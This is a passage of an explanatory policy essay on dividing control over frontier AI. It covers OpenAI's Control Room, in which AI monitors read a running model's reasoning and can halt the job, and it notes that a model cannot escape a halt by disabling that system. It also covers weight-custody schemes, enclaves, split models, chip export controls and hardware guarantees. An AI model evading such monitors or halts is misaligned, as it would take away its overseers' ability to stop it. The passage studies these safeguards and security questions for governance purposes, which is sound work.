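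The same month, OpenAI announced a central system for halting models in its research infrastructure. The system, described in *Control Room*, tracks jobs such as training runs, tests and data processing. Other AI models read the running model's reasoning and actions, and can raise an alarm or pause the job if they detect a problem.

*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains how a halt works. The monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. The halt can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions briefly, much as DNS resolvers store answers from the root. OpenAI wants to make the halt immediate.

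Domain names would keep working for a while without the root servers, but if Control Room breaks down, or someone disables or tampers with it, every job it covers stops until it is working again. A model therefore can't escape a halt just by disabling Control Room, but one fault could also stop all of OpenAI's frontier research. OpenAI can probably tolerate that in research, but a hospital that relied on a model couldn't. The company has separate means of withdrawing models from its public services.

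Control Room gives nobody outside OpenAI any control. The company decides what its monitors look for and when to halt or restart a job. If officials thought a model was too dangerous even for OpenAI's own researchers to use, they would have to persuade the company or order it to stop. Of the two bills, only the FRONTIER Act expressly covers a developer's internal use of a model.

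## Could custody of model weights be divided?

OpenAI's Control Room can halt a model only on machines that OpenAI runs, so it couldn't stop a stolen copy running elsewhere.

The leading developers can probably keep out ordinary criminals, but not the best government hackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report of 4 December that places OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale for protecting weights. Only levels 4 and 5 cover state-backed attackers. Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in its August risk report, Anthropic had called sophisticated insiders, and state hackers using previously unknown flaws, "out of scope" for its current safeguards.

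A company's own leaders could also misuse its weights, and better defenses against outsiders wouldn't stop them. One possible answer to both problems, modeled on the DNS root's signing key, is to require several people to act together, including some from outside the company. But ICANN uses that key only about four times a year and never has to reveal it, whereas a developer uses its weights for every answer. A model that handles a billion queries a day would receive about 11,600 a second, too many for any committee to approve one by one.

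### What a quorum could approve

A quorum can govern events that are rare enough to discuss and important enough to justify the delay.

| Event | Could a quorum govern it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the weights | Yes, with a demanding rule | It happens rarely, and nobody can undo it |
| Copying the weights to a new site | Yes | Staff plan it well ahead, and each copy gives thieves another target |
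| Removing a major safeguard | Yes | It changes what every user can do with the model |
| Offering a new model to customers | Yes | Months of preparation leave time for a vote |
| Everyday research on the model | Only through general permission in advance | Staff run too many experiments to vote on each |
| Answering a query | No | There are thousands every second |
| Halting the model in an emergency | One holder should be enough | Waiting for others could be dangerous |

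The effect of dividing custody depends heavily on who the holders are. Suppose three of the five are employees and two are outsiders. If any three can approve a copy, the employees can do so without the outsiders. If it takes four, at least one outsider has to agree, but any two holders can then block a copy that the company urgently needs.

A quorum also needs to cover every route to the weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), proposes limiting how many people can access weights on their own. Researchers would do their ordinary work through special interfaces that the company can secure. They could test or retrain a model this way without having their own copy, and only unusual requests would need a vote.

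Companies that hold digital currencies for their customers already rely on quorums. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026) proposes a version in which each member signs a request and the group jointly produces a seal for that one operation. The members make the seal from secret shares, so a thief who stole enough signing keys but none of the shares couldn't produce it. Because each seal covers one operation, an approval to copy a model to a data centre in Ohio couldn't be used to send it anywhere else.

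However, a currency's network rejects a payment that lacks the right approval, while a stolen model works without any approval. The quorum therefore has power only if the machines that store the weights block any export without a seal, and no administrator can bypass that block. DigiNotar's two-person rule failed because the intruder could bypass it.

### Why splitting the decryption key isn't enough

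A developer could encrypt its weights and divide the key among several holders by secret sharing, as ICANN does with the secret that unlocks its backup. A thief who copied only the stored file could not use the weights. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a file format that could support this arrangement. The format encrypts each block of weights with a separate key and locks those keys with a master key, which a remote service releases only to a computer that meets conditions written into the file.

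A computer has to decrypt a model's weights to run it. The CryptoTensors software decrypts each block of weights when it is first used and then keeps the readable version in memory. In a test on a model with 32 billion weights, encryption raised the loading time from 21 seconds to 108. After loading, the model produced text as fast as an unencrypted one, because the key was no longer needed.

The holders of a divided key would lose their influence once the model was decrypted into the machine's memory. They could refuse to help the next time the machine restarted, but until then anyone able to read its memory could copy the entire model. Zhu and colleagues set out to stop a thief who has the file but not the keys, and they don't claim to prevent copying from memory.

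Homomorphic encryption could in principle let a computer run the model without ever decrypting it, but it is extremely slow. Zhu and colleagues cite a result in which one pass through a model of about 100 million parameters took several minutes. A language model typically makes one pass for each word or fragment of a word that it writes. At three minutes a pass, an answer of 200 fragments would take ten hours, and frontier models are thousands of times larger. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate together without showing each other their data, but it is also impractical for large models because it requires so much communication.

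### Weight enclaves

If readable weights have to exist somewhere, a developer can at least make them very hard to steal. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is working on this with AI companies, data centre operators, chip providers and national security experts, according to its *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Security at SL5, the top level of the RAND scale, should withstand a major operation by the most capable states. The task force compares such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

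The first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) puts the weights in "Weight Enclaves" inside a network with no connection to the internet. Each enclave must fit in a single facility and runs only code that the company has tested and signed. Staff can't write and run new code inside it. Any operation on the weights needs approval from two people, at least one of whom holds the highest of five internal clearances.

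The most distinctive protection is a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and the hardware lets out 100 kilobytes a second, about 50 pages of plain text. Copying the weights out would take 116 days, even for an intruder who controlled every computer inside. The company can send larger amounts only on encrypted disks or similar media, which guards can watch.

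The limit works much better for a company's internal model than for a public chatbot. If a million customers each receive 200 bytes of text a second, the connection must carry 200 megabytes a second, and an intruder who took it over could remove the whole terabyte in about 83 minutes. Thiergart and colleagues recognize that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the output that must leave. They wrote the draft mainly for a company whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves and may be worth more for internal use than for sales.

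The task force wants companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. That will require better chips. The draft calls for processors that decrypt the weights internally and hide them from the rest of the computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and chipmakers generally don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks. An attacker might also leak data by combining operations that are harmless individually.

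Training one model across several sites may become impossible because enclaves can't have direct network connections with each other. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether a private company can vet its employees well enough without government help.

The two-person rule would make it harder for a single employee to steal a model, but both people can work for the same chief executive. Under the draft, the company's own security chief or site manager also certifies the facility. An enclave therefore protects the company's control without dividing it. Outsiders would gain some control if one of the two approvals had to come from them, and that approval would be harder to bypass in an enclave than in an ordinary data centre.

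### Splitting the model itself

A neural network consists of layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers from the previous layer and passes the result on. Developers already spread the layers of a large model over many machines. If different organizations ran those machines, they could answer queries together without any of them holding the whole model.

But a patient thief could join, copy one group of layers, leave, and rejoin under another name until he had every group. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make such a collection useless by constantly changing the pieces without changing what they do together.

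As a simple example, suppose Anna multiplies whatever she receives by 6 and passes the result to Ben, who multiplies it by 5, so together they multiply by 30. They then pick a random number, say 2. Anna multiplies her number by it and Ben divides his by it, giving 12 and 2.5, which still multiply to 30. Next they pick 3, giving 36 and 5/6, which also multiply to 30. A thief who copied Anna's 12 after the first change and Ben's 5/6 after the second would have two numbers that multiply to 10 instead of 30.

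The thief could repair this pair, because Ben's machine had to receive the 3 to make the change. But after another change, by 4, the gap between Anna's old number and Ben's new one is 3 × 4, and someone who has just arrived at Ben's machine knows only the 4. Participants delete each random number after using it, and newcomers must wait for two changes before joining.

In a real model, Anna and Ben hold tables of numbers called matrices. The random number becomes a random matrix, and instead of dividing, Ben multiplies by its inverse, the matrix that cancels it. In the larger of the two models that the researchers used to test answers, each random matrix has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, or about 4.2 million entries, which is too many to guess.

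Layers also contain steps other than multiplication, and a random matrix would disrupt those steps. The researchers therefore insert the matrix and its inverse between the last multiplication in one layer and the first in the next, so that the two cancel before any such step. In most language models, some data also bypasses the main calculations in each layer. This ties every piece to its neighbors on both sides, so a thief needs all the pieces from almost the same moment.

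Long and colleagues tested the method on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and a Llama model with 1 billion. After 10,000 changes, the models predicted text essentially as well as before. The less precise arithmetic that developers often use to save memory caused rounding errors to build up until they ruined the models, but keeping a more precise copy of each piece on disk solved this. Changing the Llama model every 30 seconds added about 3% to response times, 0.1% to the data sent between machines and 10% to memory use.

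The method also worked during training. Three sizes of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, learned as well with the changes as without them, though training took 1.6% longer. This held for random matrices that only rotate or reflect the data, but matrices that also stretched the data substantially made training worse. The method doesn't work with Adam, a common training algorithm, because Adam's record of past adjustments lacks information that the changes require.

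The researchers then simulated a theft by assembling a Llama model from layers that didn't match. It performed about as badly as a model with random weights. They repaired it with further training, but reaching a set level of accuracy took at least 60% of the text and computing needed to reach that level from scratch. That makes the theft nearly pointless for an ordinary thief. A government with the resources for this retraining might still find the savings useful, though it could probably train its own model too.

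The 60% figure comes from one attack on a small model, so a better attack might need less. For example, a thief who saw the same input pass between two layers at two different times could calculate the missing matrix directly. Long and colleagues consider this attack impractical and easy to prevent. A public service would have to prevent it while letting customers enter any text, including repeated questions.

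### The odds of collecting every piece

Long and colleagues estimate the chance that a thief gets a complete matching set as

(T − 2)(3pR)^S

Here S is the number of pieces, R is the number of copies of each piece, p is the share of all participating machines that the thief controls, and T is the number of periods between changes. Pieces match if they come from three consecutive periods. In three periods, the thief has 3R chances to receive a given piece, each with probability p, so his probability of receiving it is roughly 3pR. He needs all S pieces, so the formula raises this to the power of S. There are T − 2 ways to choose three consecutive periods.

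Suppose the thief controls 1% of the machines and the model has 10 pieces with 5 copies each. Then 3pR is 0.15, and 0.15¹⁰ is about 5.8 in a billion. Over a million periods, or 347 days with a change every 30 seconds, the risk is about 0.6%. The formula overestimates the risk, and the exact version gives about 0.3%. Without the changes, and with machines reassigned at random each period, the same thief would have a 94% chance of collecting all ten pieces within 100 periods, or 50 minutes.

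The risk is very sensitive to the thief's share of the machines. If he controls 2% of them, the exact risk rises from 0.3% to about 77%. His share has to include the machines of everyone secretly working with him and every machine he has hacked. A flaw in software that all participants run could give him control of most of the network at once.

The estimate also assumes that the system assigns machines at random from a large pool and most participants are honest. The researchers simulated everything on a single machine, without the delays and hardware leaks of a real network. They work for Pluralis Research, which builds systems for training models over the internet, so they have a commercial interest in the method. They want people who contribute computing power to share the income from a model, which would be impossible if any of them could take a copy.

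A few governments or large companies couldn't copy this design without changing it. If one of five equal partners tried to steal the model, p would be 20%, and random assignment would give that partner about a 70% chance of getting every piece in any three periods. Each partner would instead need to keep the same layers permanently. With ten partners holding one piece each, a thief would have to compromise all ten.

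But all ten partners would also have to be working for the model to answer. If each is available 99% of the time, independently of the others, the model would be down almost 10% of the time. Giving each piece to two partners would cut this to about 0.1%, although the thief could then steal each piece from the less secure of its two holders.

This arrangement goes further than the quorums described above, because the partners would control the model's use as well as its movement. The holders of any one piece could stop the model by disconnecting, though in an open network newcomers could replace them. Long and colleagues warn that people could use their design to run harmful services without fear of a takedown. The design also prevents safety researchers from examining the complete weights. They suggest that participants monitor the model's behavior together, but this is a poor substitute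 for examining the weights.

### Models outside anyone's custody

None of these methods affects weights that are already public. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, it gave up the power to withdraw the model or to insist on safeguards. A quorum could have delayed that decision.

Competitors can also learn from a model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the US agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. A rule that five people must approve every copy of the weights would not be triggered, because the model is only answering what look like ordinary queries. Such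 queries can also reveal a few of the weights themselves. Long and colleagues cite work by Carlini and colleagues, who recovered one layer of a commercial model this way in 2024.

Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the things to protect because they can be used to distill the model. Developers can limit distillation by watching for suspicious accounts and restricting their strongest models to vetted customers, but every such limit makes the model less useful to honest customers.

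A rival can also develop a similar model independently, however well the first developer guards its weights. Good custody keeps an ability scarce only until someone else builds a model that has it. If open-weight models are six months behind, preventing a theft gives defenders roughly six months to repair vulnerable software. That period could shrink, since CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cites researchers who think China's embrace of open weights is narrowing the gap between its models and America's.

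### The case for open weights

If custody worked, the strongest models would stay with a few companies and any government that can give those companies orders. Open weights are the best protection against depending on them. A business with its own copy of a model wouldn't lose it to an order like the one that shut down two Anthropic models in June 2026. The developer also couldn't raise the price, read the business's queries or quietly change how the model behaves. Independent researchers could study the weights directly.

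Customers seem to value this independence. In *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, Maor (2026) attributes the spread of open-weight models to lower costs, privacy and greater control. Maor also warns that many organizations adopt these models without dealing with the risks. A business that runs its own model has to monitor it and fix its security problems itself.

Open weights spread the ability to run a model but not the ability to train the next one. If the few companies that publish strong models stopped doing so, everyone else would be left with models that slowly went out of date. The largest models also need expensive equipment to run. One with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fill the memory of about 31 consumer graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. Companies, universities and governments can manage that, but most individuals are limited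 to smaller models.

Publication also gives the model to people who will remove its safeguards. Suppose ten million people download a model and one in a million of them wants to cause mass death. If the model mainly helps those ten people write spam, society can cope, and the protection against concentrated power probably outweighs the harm. If it could guide them through making a biological weapon, the freedom of the other users wouldn't make up for the risk. The case for open weights is therefore strong for most models today, but it weakens as models become more dangerous.

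A compromise would be to keep each new model private for a fixed period, perhaps six months, while outside testers look for dangerous abilities. If publication then needed a quorum's approval, established companies with seats on it could hold back their competitors' models indefinitely. If the quorum instead had to approve any extension of the delay, a model would become public unless most of the holders agreed to keep it private. Either version would achieve little unless it also covered the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open-weight models.

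## Could control of AI compute be divided?

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but running it takes chips, and training its successor takes a large number of them. Only a few companies work at each stage of the chip supply chain. The shares below are approximate and date from 2025.

| Stage | Who dominates it | Which governments can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia, with at least 80% of sales | United States |
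| Making the chips | TSMC, with about 90% of the most advanced ones | Taiwan, and the United States because TSMC relies on American tools and software |
| Lithography machines, which print the circuits | ASML, the only maker of the most advanced type | Netherlands, and the United States because the machines contain American parts |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chips | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, with nearly all of it | South Korea and the United States |
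| Renting out computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, with 62% of cloud spending | Mainly the United States, plus the country that hosts each data centre |

A new AI chip depends on the first four stages, so several governments can each block its production. No country has a complete supply chain for frontier chips, as Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Nobody planned this division of control, and it's lopsided, because the US government has some power at every stage while China dominates none. This control also covers only new chips, since TSMC can refuse an order but can't switch off chips it has already made.

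### Export controls and what gets past them

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a license to send advanced AI chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The government sometimes relaxes this control. It decided to allow sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip from an earlier generation, partly to keep Chinese companies using American designs. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) concludes that the sales help those companies train frontier models in the short term but don't seem to slow China's effort to replace American chips.

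Until recently, a Chinese company could also rent chips in a third country. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November, requires a license to supply a data centre that will rent a significant amount of computing to such a company. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a license. The rule applies to data centres "wherever located", although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes it as covering those in embargoed countries. The rule exempts recommendation systems on shopping sites and social media.

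The rule adds a separate license requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. American-owned companies there are exempt if their suppliers file reports. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), chip factories must also presume that an advanced chip is restricted, and unapproved designers now have fewer ways to prove otherwise.

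BIS put the rule into effect within days of announcing it and asked for public comments afterwards. According to the agency's press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, not BIS (BIS, 2026). So although several governments could block the supply of chips, the US can change the terms for data centres around the world without asking the others.

It has much less power over chips after their sale. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research center, calls it "indisputable" that chips are reaching China illegally, but gives no total. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up there. If each chip, with its share of the cooling, draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, that would be 750,000 to a million chips.

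Part of their evidence comes from trade statistics. By value, China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan records exporting to China. Taiwan lists the country it ships to, while China lists the country of manufacture, so the difference is mostly equipment that passed through other countries. Some of that equipment is ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But the servers that passed through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary ones. The statistics make large-scale smuggling very likely, but they can't confirm the 1.5 gigawatt figure, which relies on data that the authors' firm sells to subscribers.

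Nanos and colleagues also cite a report that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. If the report is true, the new rule has had a quick effect through a handful of suppliers. They note that one gap remains, because a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

### Finding out where a chip is

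BIS has few people to follow chips through a chain of resellers, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes cracking down on smuggling as almost impossible with the bureau's resources. The Chip Security Act would make exported chips easier to trace. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism. This could be site inspections, statements from the owner, or a signal from the chip. Rehman objects that the bill asks only for "periodic" inspections, and an owner who knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it. In mid-November, Congress was still deciding whether to include the bill in the annual defence act, with a final text due in December.

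The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the bill's requirements potentially infeasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives told Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, the opposite, though he has nothing in writing. Researchers also think the basic method would work, and IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* found that a software-only version would be feasible and fairly cheap.

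The method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server in Singapore sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. In optical fiber, a signal covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 2 milliseconds means the chip is at most 200 kilometers away. From Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometers away, the reply would take at least 38 milliseconds, and a smuggler could only make it slower.

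A slow reply might only mean a congested network, so someone has to check the chip's location in person. A fast reply is convincing only if the chip's private key is still inside the chip, because a smuggler who extracted the key could have a small computer in Singapore reply in the chip's place. CSET thinks the method would produce useful leads and raise smugglers' costs, but with serious limitations. It wants a certified third party to run the servers. That seems wise, because Nvidia would otherwise be checking its own customers, a conflict of interest similar to that of DigiNotar's auditor.

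Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking doesn't suit the way companies build, deploy and move chips. Other critics fear government surveillance. CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that companies would hold the location data and tell the government only about credible evidence of smuggling or tampering. In any case, the location of a data centre chip reveals little about anyone's private life, and nothing about who is renting the chip or what they are doing with it.

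### Finding out what chips are doing

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how two governments could check that neither was secretly training a very large model. Inspectors would first count the chips in each large data centre, then account for the time those chips were in use.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the operator can prove what the chips were doing for 95% of that time, 360,000 chip-hours remain unexplained. A forbidden training run that needs 5 million chip-hours would take about 14 months using only the unexplained hours. But 14 such data centres working together could finish it in one month, so inspectors have to consider all of a country's sites together.

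To test the operator's records, inspectors could rerun parts of a few randomly chosen jobs. They would have to do this in a data centre that both countries trusted not to leak the code, which Scher and Thiergart consider a demanding requirement. Measuring electricity use is less intrusive, but a government could probably disguise a training run as something else.

They find a limit on data connections more promising. Inspectors could let groups of, say, 128 chips exchange data freely within the group but allow very little data in or out. Answering questions produces short texts, which would fit within the limit. Standard training requires each group to share its changes to the model with the others. For a model of 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, one full exchange is 200 gigabytes, which would take 2.3 days at a megabyte a second. The limit is less effective against training methods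 that compress these exchanges or make them less often.

Inspectors could start counting chips straight away if governments let them in, and whistleblowing and staff interviews need no new technology either. Most other methods still needed years of development when Scher and Thiergart were writing.

### Guarantees built into the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the chips themselves provide the proof. Each AI chip and its memory would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, called a guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could encrypt the data and sign statements about it.

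For example, two countries might agree to limit the number of operations used to train any model. The guarantee processors in a data centre could add up the operations and sign a statement that the total was below the limit, without revealing the exact figure or the model. If someone tried to open an enclosure, it would erase the private key used for signing. It could also blow thousands of tiny fuses to destroy the AI chip. The modules that hold the DNS root's signing key erase it in a similar way, but ICANN keeps them in guarded safes, whereas an AI chip's owner could attack the enclosure in private for months.

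Governments could use these devices in two ways. The first is a verification agreement, under which owners could run whatever they liked but would have to prove they had kept to the limits. A country that refused would face retaliation, probably starting with the others abandoning the limits too.

Alternatively, the devices could enforce a ruleset, a set of conditions built into the chip's firmware. The chip would refuse to train a model above the limit unless, say, the model had passed certain safety tests. This doesn't depend on anyone keeping a promise, but someone has to write a program that can recognize dangerous computing. Aarne and Petrie admit that this may not be entirely possible, because the danger often lies in what people do with the results. They suggest having the chips block a few especially risky kinds of training and relying on verification for the rest.

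Some of the components exist. Chips that encrypt data while processing it are on sale, and open-source projects such as OpenTitan have designed security processors that engineers could adapt. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* reports that mature methods can restrict where a chip will operate. The complete device was still a proposal in April 2025, and nobody had shown that an enclosure could withstand a determined government. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Two years later, no government had put its AI chips under rules that other governments help control.

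### Who could change the rules?

A guarantee processor would accept new rules only if they carried the right signatures. In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, a few major states or blocs act as approvers, and all of them must sign any change. Each ruleset expires after a fixed period, so nobody can keep using an old one. If the approvers can't agree on a new ruleset, a smaller number of them, such as a majority, can extend the current one.

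| | Proposed chip ruleset | Root's key signing key |
|---|---|---|
| What the signers approve | The rules themselves | Verisign's working keys, but not the contents of the root zone |
| How many must sign | All for a change, perhaps a majority for an extension | Three of the seven officers at one site |
| Whether one signer can block | Yes for a change, no for an extension | No |
| How long an approval lasts | Perhaps three months | Normally three months |
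| What happens if approvals stop | Chips lock, or allow only a baseline of permitted computing | Resolvers that check signatures reject every name |

Three signatures out of seven are enough for the root keys because the officers have no national interest in which working keys Verisign uses. But the approvers of a chip ruleset would be deciding what their rivals may build, so each would want a veto.

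Requiring everyone's consent makes abusive rules very unlikely but also blocks many useful ones. Suppose there are five approvers, and each independently has an 80% chance of supporting a sensible new restriction and a 20% chance of supporting an abusive one. All five would approve the sensible restriction only 33% of the time and the abusive one 0.03% of the time. If four votes were enough, the figures would be 74% and 0.7%. Under unanimity, the approver least worried about AI effectively sets the level of caution for everyone, and adding approvers makes it more likely that one of them is unworried.

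Under supermajority voting, a group of states could pass rules that hurt one country, for instance by slowing down a type of chip that only its companies use. A country can block such a change by itself only if it holds enough votes. If a change needs k of n votes to pass, blocking it takes n − k + 1 votes, or four out of ten when seven are needed. (Aarne and Petrie give n − k, which is one too few.) Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on some form of veto. Smaller states could share a veto as a bloc.

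If rules expire, each approver can threaten to withhold its signature, because without new signatures every chip in the world would eventually lock. Letting a majority extend the old rules removes that threat but makes it possible to cheat. Suppose the approvers agree on a stricter ruleset, but some of them also secretly sign an extension of the old one. They could use it to run chips in a hidden data centre under the old rules, and those chips couldn't detect that new rules existed. A single approver could do this if extensions needed only one signature, but if they needed most of the signatures, a few approvers could again threaten to let every chip lock by refusing to sign.

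Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips report which version they are running, though a government could hide chips and claim they were lost in transit. They also suggest keeping each approver's key in a device that refuses to sign two conflicting versions. Public logs might also help. If chips rejected any extension without a public log's timestamp, as browsers reject unlogged certificates, an approver couldn't sign one without the others finding out.

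Some people might want to keep each approver's power to stop AI development by withholding a signature, because development would then continue only if they all consented. But few people would accept that power over the chips that run hospitals and banks, so it would have to apply only to chips used for research.

A baseline ruleset would soften the effects of a deadlock by permanently allowing some computing, such as any work on a small group of chips with slow outside connections, or running models that the approvers had already accepted as safe. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. It would protect users from an abusive majority, and a state might accept having no veto if it could fall back on the baseline. The DNS root has no equivalent, although a resolver's operator can switch off signature checking in an emergency, which a chip's owner couldn't do. Early versions of the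 technology probably couldn't support a baseline.

The designers could also build the system so that its rules can only be loosened. That would reassure owners who fear new demands, but the first rules would have to be strict enough for dangers that nobody had yet discovered.

### Checking the chips themselves

A government that takes part in the scheme would be the attacker best able to defeat it. It might bribe someone at the factory to alter the guarantee processors, or open enclosures in a laboratory until it found a way past the sensors. Commercial security chips aren't built for this, because their makers are in a hurry and customers can't easily judge how secure they are. Aarne and Petrie therefore favor an open design that experts from all sides review. If rivals still didn't trust the design, each device could contain two guarantee processors, one made by each side, and lock whenever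 their outputs differed. Either side could then block a backdoor hidden in the other's processor, but the chips would be more expensive.

Inspectors would also take 1 in every 1,000 finished devices at random, test it thoroughly and photograph its circuits in detail. Suppose a government slips 1,000 altered chips into production. Each has a 99.9% chance of avoiding inspection, so the chance that they all do is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The inspectors therefore have about a 63% chance of catching at least one. With 3,000 altered chips that chance rises to 95%, and with 10 it falls to 1%.

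Sampling is therefore useful against secret training, which takes many chips, but does little to prevent theft, because one altered device may be enough to extract a model's weights. The 63% figure also assumes that inspectors always recognize an altered chip. If they recognize only half, it falls to 39%. Sending each customer a random selection of chips also helps, because a government that had altered a batch couldn't be sure of receiving it.

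After delivery, inspectors would visit data centres at random to look for tampering, and intelligence agencies would search for hidden sites. The scheme doesn't need a perfect enclosure if these checks are likely to expose a large violation.

### Would rivals keep such an agreement?

Aarne and Petrie model two rival blocs that have agreed to limits on AI. They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1. If one bloc cheats, the other abandons the limits once it finds out, and they race. The model has three parameters:

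- W is the value of winning the race.
- D is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both.
- p is the chance that the bloc that cheated first wins, if there is no catastrophe.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0, so the expected value of cheating is W × (1 − D) × p. A bloc does better by keeping the agreement if that value is below 1.

With W at 1.5 and D at 10%, cheating is worth 1.35p, so the agreement is stable if p is below 74%. Aarne and Petrie think quick detection would probably keep the cheater's chances below that. They consider 10% reasonable for D partly because the median machine learning researcher in a 2023 survey put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more, and an uncontrolled race should be riskier than AI development in general.

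Their paper also states that the agreement is stable for any p if D is above 1/W, but the formula gives a threshold of 1 − 1/W. When W is 1.5, the agreement is therefore stable once the risk of catastrophe passes 33%, not 67%.

The result depends heavily on guesses about what governments want. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the limit on p drops from 74% to 56%. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that treating defeat as equal to catastrophe also makes cheating look less attractive than it is, since most governments would rather lose a technology race than a nuclear war. If losing is worth 0.5, a cheater with W at 1.5 and D at 10% needs only a 61% chance of winning. The model shows that collapse isn't logically inevitable, but it can't predict whether a real agreement would hold.

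It also gives a reason to prefer verification to a binding ruleset. A bloc that catches its rival cheating on a verification agreement can use all its own chips freely the same day, whereas under a ruleset its chips would keep enforcing limits that the rival had escaped.

Aarne and Petrie warn of a worse case, in which one state secretly finds a flaw that frees huge numbers of its chips from the rules, then refuses to sign any update, leaving the other approvers unable to repair the flaw or loosen their own restrictions. They could either extend the old ruleset and remain bound by it, or let it expire and have their chips lock. Suppose this raised the cheater's chance of winning from 60% to 80%. With W at 1.5 and D at 10%, the value of cheating would rise from 0.81 to 1.08, and the agreement would no longer be stable.

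Letting a supermajority approve repairs would remove the single veto, but it would again let states combine against one of their number. The authors think important states might reject a ruleset altogether for fear of being trapped this way. Verification is also risky, because if it broke down, everyone would have unrestricted chips ready for a sudden race. It still seems the better place to start, since a mistake in its design wouldn't leave one side helpless.

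### Abuse, old chips and training across many sites

A government could also turn these controls against its own citizens. If chips needed an operating license that the local government regularly renewed, officials could shut down a newspaper's or an opposition party's AI system by refusing to renew the license. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a license from any one of several major states should be enough to keep a chip running, so that disabling it would require all of them to agree. This would protect dissidents, but it would also let a single state protect an ally that was breaking the rules.

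They would keep such controls off phones and personal computers. They argue that verification alone adds little to a government's power, because owners know what they are being asked to prove and can refuse. That argument is less reassuring where refusing is a crime. They also expect that governments that come to see AI as comparable to nuclear weapons will impose some oversight anyway, and an open design controlled by several countries would be better than secret orders from one.

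Chips without guarantee processors would remain in use for years. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on manufacturers' records, followed by inspections and, where possible, refitting. They expect the census to find nearly all of these chips, because a few multinational companies own most AI chips. The smuggling estimates make this look optimistic. If hundreds of thousands of chips have already reached China under false paperwork, a census could easily miss enough to train a large model. But the problem would shrink over time. If the world's total AI computing power doubled every year, today's chips would provide only an eighth of it after three years, even if none wore out.

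A government could also spread a forbidden training run over many small data centres. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors might have to watch sites with only about 5,000 chips, because a country trying to hide a run would avoid its largest sites. Guarantee processors could detect the exchanges between sites, but only on chips fitted with these processors. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could train a frontier model on home computers, so they would exempt gaming chips unless someone began to stockpile them.

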